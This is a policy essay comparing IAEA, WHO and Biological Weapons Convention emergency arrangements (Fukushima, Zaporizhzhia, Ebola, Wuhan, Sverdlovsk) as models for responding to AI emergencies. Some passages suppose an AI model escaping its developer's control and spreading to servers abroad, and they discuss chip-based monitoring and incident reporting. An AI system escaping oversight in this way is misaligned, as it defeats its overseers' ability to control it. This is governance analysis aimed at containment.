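The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to warn others, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that may spread a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident, along with information that helps others predict where the material will go. The state where the accident happened decides whether it is serious enough to report, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to do so. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a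 cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility. The duty to notify may not have applied, because the amounts were harmless in the rest of Europe, but nobody could make Russia explain the release.

Under the Convention on Assistance, a state may ask for help from the IAEA or another government, which can decline. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the work on its territory. The treaty also settles some questions in advance, which saves time in an emergency. Foreign helpers get immunity from prosecution for what they do on duty, and the requesting state handles claims against them, although countries may opt out of these provisions when they join.

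The IAEA has few emergency specialists of its own to send. It relies on the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of teams and equipment that around forty countries have offered. The teams' skills include finding lost radioactive sources, measuring contamination and treating radiation injuries. When a request arrives, the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre matches it with an offer, and the governments agree on a plan and who pays. A registered team remains under its own government, which may refuse to send it.

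A case in Georgia, from before the network took its present form, shows how well this kind of help can work. In December 2001 three men collecting wood near the village of Lia found two hot metal objects, which were abandoned Soviet power sources. They slept beside them for warmth and fell ill with radiation sickness. Georgia had no reason to hide anything and asked the IAEA for help in early January. The agency helped plan the recovery of the power sources, which Georgian crews completed about a month later, and arranged for hospitals in Paris and Moscow to treat the two most badly injured men.

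The IAEA played a limited part in the response to the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear power station in March 2011. A tsunami knocked out the cooling, and three reactors melted down. Firefighters, soldiers and the operator's staff cooled the reactors. The IAEA's emergency centre passed on information that Japan had confirmed, but critics complained that its bulletins were slow and added little. Yukiya Amano, the Director General, flew to Tokyo within a week, and the agency sent teams to measure radiation and advise on food. A full IAEA fact-finding mission did not arrive until late May.

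This was partly because the agency's mandate did not allow it to give orders to Japan or the plant's owner. It is also hard to see what a few dozen foreigners could have done in the first days that people who knew the reactors could not. The clearest failing was in information. Later that year, governments asked the agency to publish its own analysis of how an accident might develop, as well as the host country's account.

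When the war with Iran began in 2026, the IAEA (2026) put a regional network of radiation monitors on alert. On 17 May a drone strike damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, forcing the plant to rely on diesel generators. Radiation stayed normal, and the staff on shift, whom the agency had trained, handled the problem. That training probably did more good than any visiting team could have done that day. By June the IAEA (2026) had specialists on standby to go to the Gulf.

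### The mission at Zaporizhzhia

On 4 March 2022, Russian troops seized Europe's largest nuclear power station, Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Ukrainian staff kept running it under occupation, and shelling repeatedly hit the site that summer. Grossi wanted to send a mission almost from the start, but he needed safe passage through a battlefield and the agreement of two governments at war with each other.

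Ukraine and Russia disagreed about the inspectors' route. Ukraine insisted that they travel through Ukrainian-held territory, because an approach through Russian-held land might seem to recognise the occupation. Russia eventually accepted this, and Grossi led 14 people across the front line on 1 September, six months after the seizure. Two stayed behind when the rest left, and the IAEA has rotated staff through the plant ever since. In early 2023 it extended the arrangement to Ukraine's other nuclear power stations and to Chernobyl. By September 2024 it was also monitoring the electrical substations on which the plants depend (IAEA, 2024).

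The mission's staff watch, advise and report. They cannot order either army to move, and the Russians have at times kept them out of parts of the site. In May 2023 Grossi asked both sides to observe five principles, including not firing at the plant and not storing heavy weapons there, but neither army has fully complied.

Even so, a few unarmed people have been useful. They give the outside world an account of the plant's condition that is independent of both sides. In autumn 2025, Zaporizhzhia lost all outside power for about a month and had to cool its fuel with diesel generators. The IAEA negotiated local ceasefires that let repair crews from both sides reconnect the lines. That October, its teams elsewhere reported that two other Ukrainian stations had each lost a power line, according to *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (Kitsell, 2025). No serious release of radiation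 has occurred, though the mission is not the only reason. The reactors have been shut down since September 2022, and neither army wants a meltdown.

An AI or biological emergency could also arise during a war, and the IAEA's visit to Zaporizhzhia is the best evidence that an unarmed team can operate in one. That visit was still useful after six months of negotiation because a reactor stays in place, but in that time a dangerous AI model could spread to servers anywhere.

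### An IAEA for AI

An obvious objection to the analogy is that software, unlike uranium, is easy to copy. A kilogram of enriched uranium can be in only one place, and making another takes a large plant, but nobody can keep count of a model's copies. An AI agency would have to count chips instead, as the MIRI draft proposes. Chips are a reasonable substitute because the IAEA also tracks the ingredient that is hardest to get, rather than looking for bombs.

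AI would be harder to inspect because a chip does not show what its owner has used it for, whereas inspectors can measure how far somebody has enriched uranium. Nuclear work also leaves lasting physical evidence. The traces that implicated Iran came from work that had ended many years earlier, and North Korea's plutonium could be dated. A model's weights cannot be dated this way, and a company that wipes its logs may leave nothing for a late inspector to find. An AI agency would therefore need monitoring equipment in place from the beginning, and would struggle to reconstruct what it had missed.

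AI also differs from nuclear power in who owns it, though this difference matters less than people often suggest. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index, and argues that AI is moving power from governments to companies. But private companies also own many nuclear plants, including Fukushima, and the IAEA inspects them because the state has a duty to let it in. The Additional Protocol has rules for "managed access", which let a company conceal commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Governments could write similar laws for data centres, but they would find it harder to judge what they were looking at, because the best specialists work for the companies.

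The bargain behind the NPT would be hard to repeat for AI. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also encourage states to join by sharing safe applications. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose an organisation to spread access to advanced AI, but warn that general-purpose systems can be misused, which limits what the organisation could share. Since most countries can already buy access to leading models or download slightly older ones for free, an agreement would have to offer something scarcer, probably large numbers of chips.

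The biggest problem is whom the agency would inspect. The NPT's five nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they offer, and their weapons programmes are exempt. The treaty mainly stops other countries from catching up. The most dangerous AI projects are likely to be in the United States and China, both among those five powers. An agency built on the IAEA's terms could inspect a data centre in Brazil while the leading laboratories went uninspected. Ho and colleagues concede that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they think the great powers may have a common interest in safety.

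There is still a good case for creating a modest AI agency. Wasil and colleagues compare the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and under which the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The IAEA at least detected North Korea's false declaration and could report, almost to the kilogram, how much enriched uranium Iran had before the bombing. It also began with fewer powers than it has now. It was founded thirteen years before the NPT came into force, and got the Additional Protocol only after it had failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme. An AI agency could likewise start small, training inspectors and earning trust before an emergency made governments willing to give it more power.

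The emergency conventions may be the easier part to copy, because they pose little threat to anyone's secrets. An AI version could require governments to warn one another when a system escapes its developer's control and may reach computers abroad. It could also settle in advance the legal immunity and costs of visiting specialists. Governments would first have to make companies report such incidents to them. Swedish scientists in 1986 could work out where the fallout came from by studying the wind, but in July 2026 Hugging Face spent days looking for an attacker that OpenAI could have identified from its own logs.

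## The World Health Organization in outbreaks

The World Health Organization, the UN's health agency, runs a stricter warning system than the IAEA's and has sent far more people into emergencies. A government must report a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it, and WHO can ask about unreported outbreaks. But WHO can enter a country or help it only on request, and it cannot inspect a laboratory or order a quarantine.

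### What governments must report

The rules for outbreaks are in the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after China concealed the early spread of SARS. The regulations cover 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

A government must assess any worrying outbreak on its territory against four criteria: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If any two apply, the government must notify WHO. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, it must report even a single case.

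The 24-hour deadline starts when the government has assessed the event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a government that is slow to investigate can overlook an outbreak for weeks and still meet it. The duty applies whatever the origin of the event, including a laboratory leak or a deliberate release.

WHO also collects unofficial reports from news media, doctors and other governments. Before acting on one, it must ask the government concerned, which has 24 hours to reply and share what public health information it has. WHO must then offer help, which can include an assessment on site. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. Governments changed this wording from "may" to "should" when they amended the Regulations in 2024. The convention on nuclear accidents has no equivalent to the 24-hour deadline for answering questions.

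WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government first. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General takes advice from a committee of outside experts and then decides. This power is unusually independent for an international body, because one official can use it without a vote and over the affected government's objections.

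Not much happens automatically afterwards. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Governments often ignore them. During the West African Ebola epidemic, for example, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries, against WHO's advice, and faced no penalty.

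*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) treats the reporting deadlines as a model for AI, because a compulsory early report gives everyone the same information while the facts are still uncertain. The paper also proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their plans for particular emergencies in advance. Both ideas seem good, but a 24-hour rule would have helped less in 2026 than one might expect. OpenAI's staff misjudged the alerts they saw in May and June, and a deadline that starts with an assessment doesn't help until someone assesses the alerts correctly.

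### Teams by invitation

WHO relies on the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) to send people into outbreaks. The network began in April 2000 with 60 institutions and now includes universities, public health agencies, charities and UN bodies. *Deployment and Remote Support Strategies for IOA* (Loi, 2025) reports more than 300 partners and about 3,600 deployments by the end of 2024. These deployments totaled about 117,000 days in the field, an average of a little over a month each.

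A deployment starts when a health ministry asks for help through WHO. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) sends its partners a list of the skills needed, and they nominate staff. The ministry picks the people it wants, and WHO gives them contracts. WHO's *GOARN*, a page from its staff manual, puts a typical deployment at four to eight weeks, so specialists often leave soon after they have become familiar with the local setting.

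Under the Regulations, WHO may send a team only if the government has requested one or accepted an offer. This suits a ministry that wants an epidemic stopped, but it also lets a ministry with something to hide choose the specialists least likely to find it, or not request a team at all.

### West Africa, 2014 to 2016

The largest Ebola epidemic on record probably began in December 2013 with the death of a small boy in Meliandou, a village in Guinea. Nobody identified the virus until March 2014, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. The virus soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. In June Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran most of the early treatment centres, warned that the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after WHO announced the outbreak.

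WHO had hesitated partly for political reasons. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages in which officials worried that the affected governments would see a declaration as hostile and that it would hurt their economies. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, found the delay unjustifiable. An earlier declaration might not have saved many lives by itself, because a declaration does not supply beds or nurses, but most governments sent little help until after WHO made one.

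On 18 September the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. The Council had never said that about an outbreak before. The resolution asked governments to send help and lift their travel restrictions, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or order anyone to act. Even so, it is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that the Council can treat a non-military danger as a matter of collective security.

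It was also an easy case, because the three governments wanted help and no permanent member had anything to lose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Council did not pass a resolution supporting a ceasefire until 1 July 2020, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention WHO.

The day after Resolution 2177, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), with the General Assembly's support. It was the first UN mission for a health emergency. By the end of the month it had a headquarters in Accra, Ghana, which had no Ebola cases. Its first target was to isolate 70 per cent of patients and bury 70 per cent of the dead safely within 60 days. Guinea and Liberia roughly met this target, but parts of Sierra Leone did not.

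UNMEER brought helicopters, vehicles and political attention. It also had to recruit staff and invent procedures in the middle of an epidemic, while the UN's existing system for coordinating emergency aid went largely unused. The mission closed on 31 July 2015. Stocking's panel suggested that in a future crisis the Secretary-General appoint a senior envoy and work through the existing system. The UN has since done roughly that, appointing an Ebola coordinator in Congo in 2019 and another in 2026.

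Foreign armies provided much of the manpower, and each went to a country with which its government had historical ties. Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, wrote to President Obama asking for help, and the United States sent about 2,800 troops. Britain sent soldiers and medical staff to Sierra Leone and built six treatment centres there. France concentrated on Guinea. MSF, which normally keeps its distance from armed forces, had called for military units trained to handle biological hazards.

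The American treatment centres in Liberia came too late. By the time most of them opened, Ebola cases were already falling, partly because people had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Nine of the eleven never admitted an Ebola patient. Fewer people would have died if the beds had been ready in August, but it is hard to blame the planners, since nobody knew in September that cases were about to fall.

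WHO ended the emergency in March 2016. The three countries had recorded 28,616 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and 11,310 deaths.

### Eastern Congo, 2018 to 2020

The next large Ebola epidemic began in North Kivu, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where dozens of armed groups operate. The government announced the outbreak on 1 August 2018. On paper, conditions were much better than in 2014. The government wanted help, and responders had an effective experimental vaccine, which more than 300,000 people received. WHO also had an emergencies programme and a fund for starting work within days, both of which it had created in response to the West African epidemic.

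The emergency declaration took even longer. WHO's expert committee advised against one three times, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until 17 July 2019, after the virus had reached Goma, a city on the border with Rwanda. Responders had been at work for almost a year by then, so the delay probably mattered less than it had in West Africa.

Violence hindered the response far more. In the first eleven months of 2019, WHO counted about 390 attacks on health facilities in Congo, which killed 11 people and wounded 83. One of the dead was Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian epidemiologist working for WHO, whom gunmen shot at a hospital in Butembo in April. Every serious attack stopped vaccination and contact tracing (finding and monitoring people who have been near a patient), and cases rose afterwards.

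Responders had good reasons to begin travelling with police, Congolese soldiers or UN peacekeepers, but many local people regarded the army as one more armed group. In March 2019 MSF's president, Joanne Liu, said that the authorities were treating the population as a security problem and that using police to force people into treatment drove patients into hiding. WHO replied that its staff needed protection. Both were right, and a team sent to seize a laboratory would face a worse version of the same dilemma.

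The distrust had causes that no medical team could have removed. In September 2018 Patrick Vinck, of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo. About a quarter did not believe that Ebola was real, and fewer than a third trusted local authorities to act in their interests. That December the electoral commission postponed voting in both cities, which were opposition strongholds, until after the new president had taken office. It cited Ebola, and protesters promptly attacked an Ebola centre in Beni. People also noticed that foreigners had arrived with money and white jeeps for Ebola, while a measles epidemic that was killing more Congolese got much less attention.

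Some responders abused the people they had come to help. In September 2020 The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published the accounts of 51 women who said that aid workers had sexually exploited or abused them, often by demanding sex in return for a job. WHO then appointed an independent commission, which identified 83 alleged perpetrators, 21 of whom had worked for WHO, and heard nine allegations of rape. WHO later paid $250 each to at least 104 women. The journalists found the victims before WHO's complaints system did. This is a strong argument for letting local people complain to someone outside the organisation that employs the team.

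The epidemic ended in June 2020 after 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths. The response eventually worked, despite taking place in a war zone. Without the vaccine, the toll would surely have been much higher.

### Wuhan, 2020 and 2021

The governments in West Africa and Congo wanted teams to come, but China was much less willing. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in Beijing saw a public notice about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan. WHO asked the government for verification the next day and got an answer on 3 January, after the 24 hours allowed by the Regulations. WHO could not impose a penalty. Tedros declared an international emergency on 30 January.

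Staff from WHO's China office visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January 2020. A joint mission of foreign and Chinese experts toured the country in February, and a few of its members spent about a day in the city. The mission studied how to control the disease. An investigation into its origin came later, after WHO's member states asked for one in May.

WHO and China negotiated the terms that July. Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies in Wuhan, and foreign experts would review the results and build on them. The two sides would write the report together, with 17 experts each. WHO sent two people to China for the negotiations, and neither went to Wuhan.

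The full team reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, just over a year after WHO's first question, and spent its first two weeks in quarantine. That left about twelve days for visits. The team visited the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. The market had been closed and disinfected a year earlier. The team also spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

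The team asked for the raw data on 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian microbiologist on the team, said China gave them only a summary. The joint report in March 2021 rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said the same day that the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had accepted any mention of the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no further study of it.

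WHO proposed a second phase that July, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan, but China refused. WHO then set up a standing body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, which reported in June 2025. It concluded that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species, but that it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident. China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the laboratories' work and safety. One member of the group resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked WHO to remove their names.

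The mission's main mistake was to let the host state co-write the report as an equal partner. A government that can refuse entry will always get something in exchange for allowing it, but WHO might have done better to accept a shorter visit and publish its own report. That report would still have lacked the missing records. If the pandemic did begin with an accident, investigators needed to obtain samples and logbooks in the first weeks to prove it. By 2021, anyone who wanted to destroy them had had ample time. Investigators of a suspected deliberate attack would face the same difficulty.

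### Reforms, and the American departure

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or threatens to, and could overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each state must name an authority to coordinate its duties under the Regulations. A new committee reviews how well states comply, but it cannot punish them. WHO still has no right to enter a country, so the amendments would not have got a team into Wuhan any sooner.

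In June 2024, the US State Department said the amendments fully respected national sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. The Trump administration rejected them in July 2025 on the grounds that they would let WHO interfere in American policy. That objection is hard to reconcile with a text that calls WHO's recommendations non-binding. Trump had already ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and when it took effect on 22 January 2026, WHO lost what had been its largest funder.

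To avoid the same complaint, WHO's members included a clause in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted on 20 May 2025, that denies WHO any authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to make it ban travellers, require vaccination or impose a lockdown. They did this after the worst pandemic in a century, when support for stronger international powers might have been at its height. This is a reason to doubt that an AI disaster would lead governments to create a powerful response team.

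The Agreement is not yet in force, and governments cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return manufacturers would set aside part of their vaccines, tests and medicines for WHO to distribute. The bargain resembles the NPT's, since poorer countries want a definite benefit in exchange for their openness.

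Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing plans from African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts with users and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, but they differ over who would hold the data and when the duty to share benefits would begin. In November the negotiators repeated that they meant to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they do, sixty countries must still ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

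### Ebola in Congo, 2026

The amended Regulations faced a serious test within eight months. In the spring of 2026, four health workers died within four days in Ituri, the province north of North Kivu. On 15 May, a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the usual Ebola virus but has no approved vaccine or treatment. Congo announced the outbreak that day, and Uganda had confirmed two imported cases by the next day.

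Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May but judged that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. No Director-General had ever declared an international emergency before convening the expert committee (WHO, 2026). He could move this fast because both health ministers cooperated, and in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO thanked their governments for their frankness. Within 72 hours of Congo's announcement, WHO had delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies (WHO, 2026), and more than 35 specialists and first responders from WHO and the health ministry deployed.

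The United States, now outside WHO, sent its own disaster team and an initial $23 million directly to the region, according to the government broadcaster VOA. The European Union's disease agency also sent experts. Congo still received help, but it had more separate donors to deal with.

It was the fastest start to any of the big Ebola responses, and the epidemic still became the second largest ever:

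| Epidemic | Outbreak announced | Emergency declared | Days between | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 28,616 | 11,310 |
| Eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 3,470 | 2,287 |
| Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | 11,114 by 12 November | 5,433 by 12 November |

The 2026 figures come from *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026). They count only confirmed cases, while the West African total also includes suspected ones.

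The virus was already spreading before the response began. Eight of the first 13 samples tested positive, and WHO warned on 17 May that the outbreak was probably much larger than had been detected. Responders also lacked the vaccine that had helped so much in 2018. Uganda had no vaccine either, yet it stopped its own outbreak by mid-July. It had started with only a few cases and had no war in the affected area.

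In Congo, by contrast, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 31 security incidents against health workers and facilities in six months. Xinhua's *Africa CDC warns attacks on health workers hamper Ebola response* (2026) describes an early November attack on Cantine-Aloya, in North Kivu, in which gunmen killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, and burned three health facilities. Responders lost track of more than 1,000 contacts and three confirmed patients. allAfrica's *Heavy Fighting in Ituri Traps DR Congo Ebola Responders* (2026) reports that fighting in Ituri later that month forced WHO staff and other responders to shelter in a hospital's maternity ward for more than 24 hours. In early December armed groups killed two aid drivers, and Tedros called insecurity the biggest obstacle to controlling the epidemic.

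MSF made a different complaint, telling Health Policy Watch and others that a great deal of money had gone into the response but too little was reaching patients and front-line workers. It also said that disease tracking kept failing. The International Organization for Migration had found 71 people with Ebola by screening travellers on informal routes that the authorities did not monitor. Some of this is due to bad management rather than war, and more specialists from abroad might help fix it if the health ministry listened to them.

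The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* argues that the world does not need more biosecurity institutions and should instead connect the ones it has, including GOARN, so that they can mobilise faster. The 2026 epidemic supports half of that argument. WHO's existing systems responded quickly, and a new standing team could hardly have saved more than a day or two after 15 May. But better connections would not have stopped the gunmen at Cantine-Aloya. A Global Response Team would not have stopped them either unless it had brought soldiers, and the previous epidemic in the same region had shown that many patients stay away when soldiers are present.

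## Investigating a suspected biological attack or a concealed accident

WHO's teams try to stop an outbreak whatever its cause. If a government suspects that somebody released the disease on purpose, or that a neighbour's laboratory leaked it, no international inspectorate has the job of finding out. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has several hundred staff to check on chemical weapons. The biological weapons treaty has a support office of four people, and the UN Secretary-General has a list of experts to call on.

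### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a state may keep any germ or toxin for peaceful or protective work, in types and amounts that fit the work. The treaty therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, but violations are hard to recognise. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, as inspectors found at Iraq's Al Hakam plant.

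The treaty has no inspections because neither superpower insisted on them. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, doubted their military value, and was willing to sign a ban it could not check. A British draft that year would have let a state that believed it had been attacked ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

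Three articles of the Biological Weapons Convention deal with suspected violations. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem. Article VI lets a member complain to the Security Council and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Article VII requires members to help a state if the Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger. No state has invoked Article VII. In 2018 Katz and colleagues found that there was no documented procedure for requesting or providing this help, more than forty years after the treaty came into force.

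### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a text of about 200 pages. States would have had to declare their most relevant sites, such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

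The United States rejected the text that July. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons programme can fit into a few rooms and its staff can clean up quickly. It also argued that visits might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations stopped and have not resumed.

The American doubts about detection were reasonable. UNSCOM had far greater powers in Iraq than the protocol would have given anyone, and it still took four years to expose Al Hakam. But UNSCOM succeeded by checking Iraq's account against records and returning to the same sites, and the protocol would have given inspectors an account to check and some right to return. That would have made secret programmes riskier to run, though it would not have stopped all of them.

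### Russia's complaint of 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian governments replied that the laboratories did public health work, paid for with American money originally meant to secure dangerous Soviet-era materials. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

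Russia first used Article V, but the formal consultative meeting in Geneva in August and September ended without agreement. The only earlier meeting of this kind was in 1997, when Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects. In October Russia became the first state to use Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, including itself and the United States. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

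Russia's evidence was thin, and a commission of diplomats that included both accuser and accused would have been poorly suited to inspecting laboratories. But innocent governments also need inspections, and the result was unsatisfactory for Ukraine. Russia could keep repeating the accusation because no neutral body had visited the laboratories and reported what was in them.

### The current talks

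The treaty's members agreed at a conference in December 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including through measures on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus and is not designing an inspection system itself. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which negotiators have since revised, recommends creating another working group to develop one. That group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks, a permanent organisation, and ways to investigate allegations "rapidly and credibly". It would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

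The draft also includes smaller steps that would help a response team. The support office would grow from four people to seven. It would keep a register of mobile laboratories, response teams and individual experts that governments are willing to lend under Article VII, much like the IAEA's register for nuclear accidents.

By February 2026 the members all accepted that there should be a new group on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the meetings. The members disagreed over whether to mention legally binding measures. The United States wanted verification to cover only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to get rid of any they have. Other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share peaceful biotechnology.

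The negotiators settled most of the remaining text on verification in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that 93.5 per cent of the whole draft then had formal or informal agreement. Governments can still withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole package fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned several passages. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes a deep dispute in the talks over controls on exporting biological materials and technology.

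The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Some delegates are already privately wondering whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so it would be a weak basis for inspecting a laboratory.

American policy on verification is unclear. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI-driven verification system for the BWC. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* notes that neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan. AI could perhaps find suspicious patterns in trade records or declarations, but someone would still have to inspect the laboratory in person.

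### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN has a way to investigate an alleged attack. It grew out of American claims in the early 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate. His experts could not enter those areas, so they interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan, but they reached no firm conclusion. Other scientists later found that samples of yellow rain were mostly bee droppings.

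In 1987 the UN General Assembly authorized the Secretary-General to investigate reports that chemical, biological or toxin weapons have been used. The Security Council endorsed this the following year in Resolution 620. Any UN member can report an alleged use, and the Secretary-General can then open an investigation without a vote, so no country can veto it.

Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster, which now lists several hundred people and dozens of laboratories. The Secretary-General picks a team from the roster. The investigators interview witnesses, examine patients and collect samples, which they send to laboratories on the roster. They report to the Secretary-General, who passes their findings to the UN's members. The team can establish facts but cannot punish anyone, and it needs the host state's consent to enter.

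The experts on the roster have other jobs, and the UN disarmament office maintains it with very few staff. Countries such as Germany, Sweden and Switzerland have paid for training and for exercises between laboratories. This support matters because a government accused of an attack will try to discredit any result from a rival's laboratory.

Every investigation under the 1987 mandate has concerned chemical weapons. The most recent was in Syria in 2013, when the OPCW and WHO lent the UN much of the team. WHO could again lend doctors to investigate an alleged biological attack, but the OPCW has no biological counterpart that could lend weapons inspectors.

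These are the ways a government can now raise a suspicion:

| Route | What it covers | What can block it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC Article V | Any problem with the treaty | Lack of consensus | Formal meetings in 1997 and 2022 |
| BWC Article VI | A suspected violation | Too few votes in the Security Council, or a veto | One complaint, in 2022 |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Alleged use of a weapon | The host state refuses entry | Chemical cases only |
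| WHO | An outbreak of any origin | The host state refuses entry or records | Many outbreaks, including Wuhan |

The Secretary-General's Mechanism covers the alleged use of a weapon, so it does not apply to a laboratory accident or a hidden weapons programme. Only the BWC's procedures deal with a hidden programme. WHO can ask about an accident once people fall ill, but it has no right to inspect the laboratory.

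### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of over a million people now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

Anthrax damages the body differently when people inhale it. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, saw the signs of inhalation in their autopsies and hid tissue samples and notes from the authorities.

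Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation under the BWC, and Moscow repeated its claim that meat was the source. Washington could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto. Some Western scientists found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, but it was false. Meselson also doubted the US government's account of yellow rain, this time correctly, and did much to show that it came from bees. In both cases, the people who could have settled the matter early had no access.

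Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city. The team interviewed survivors and victims' families to work out where the victims had been during the day that week. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its results in November 1994, more than fifteen years after the release.

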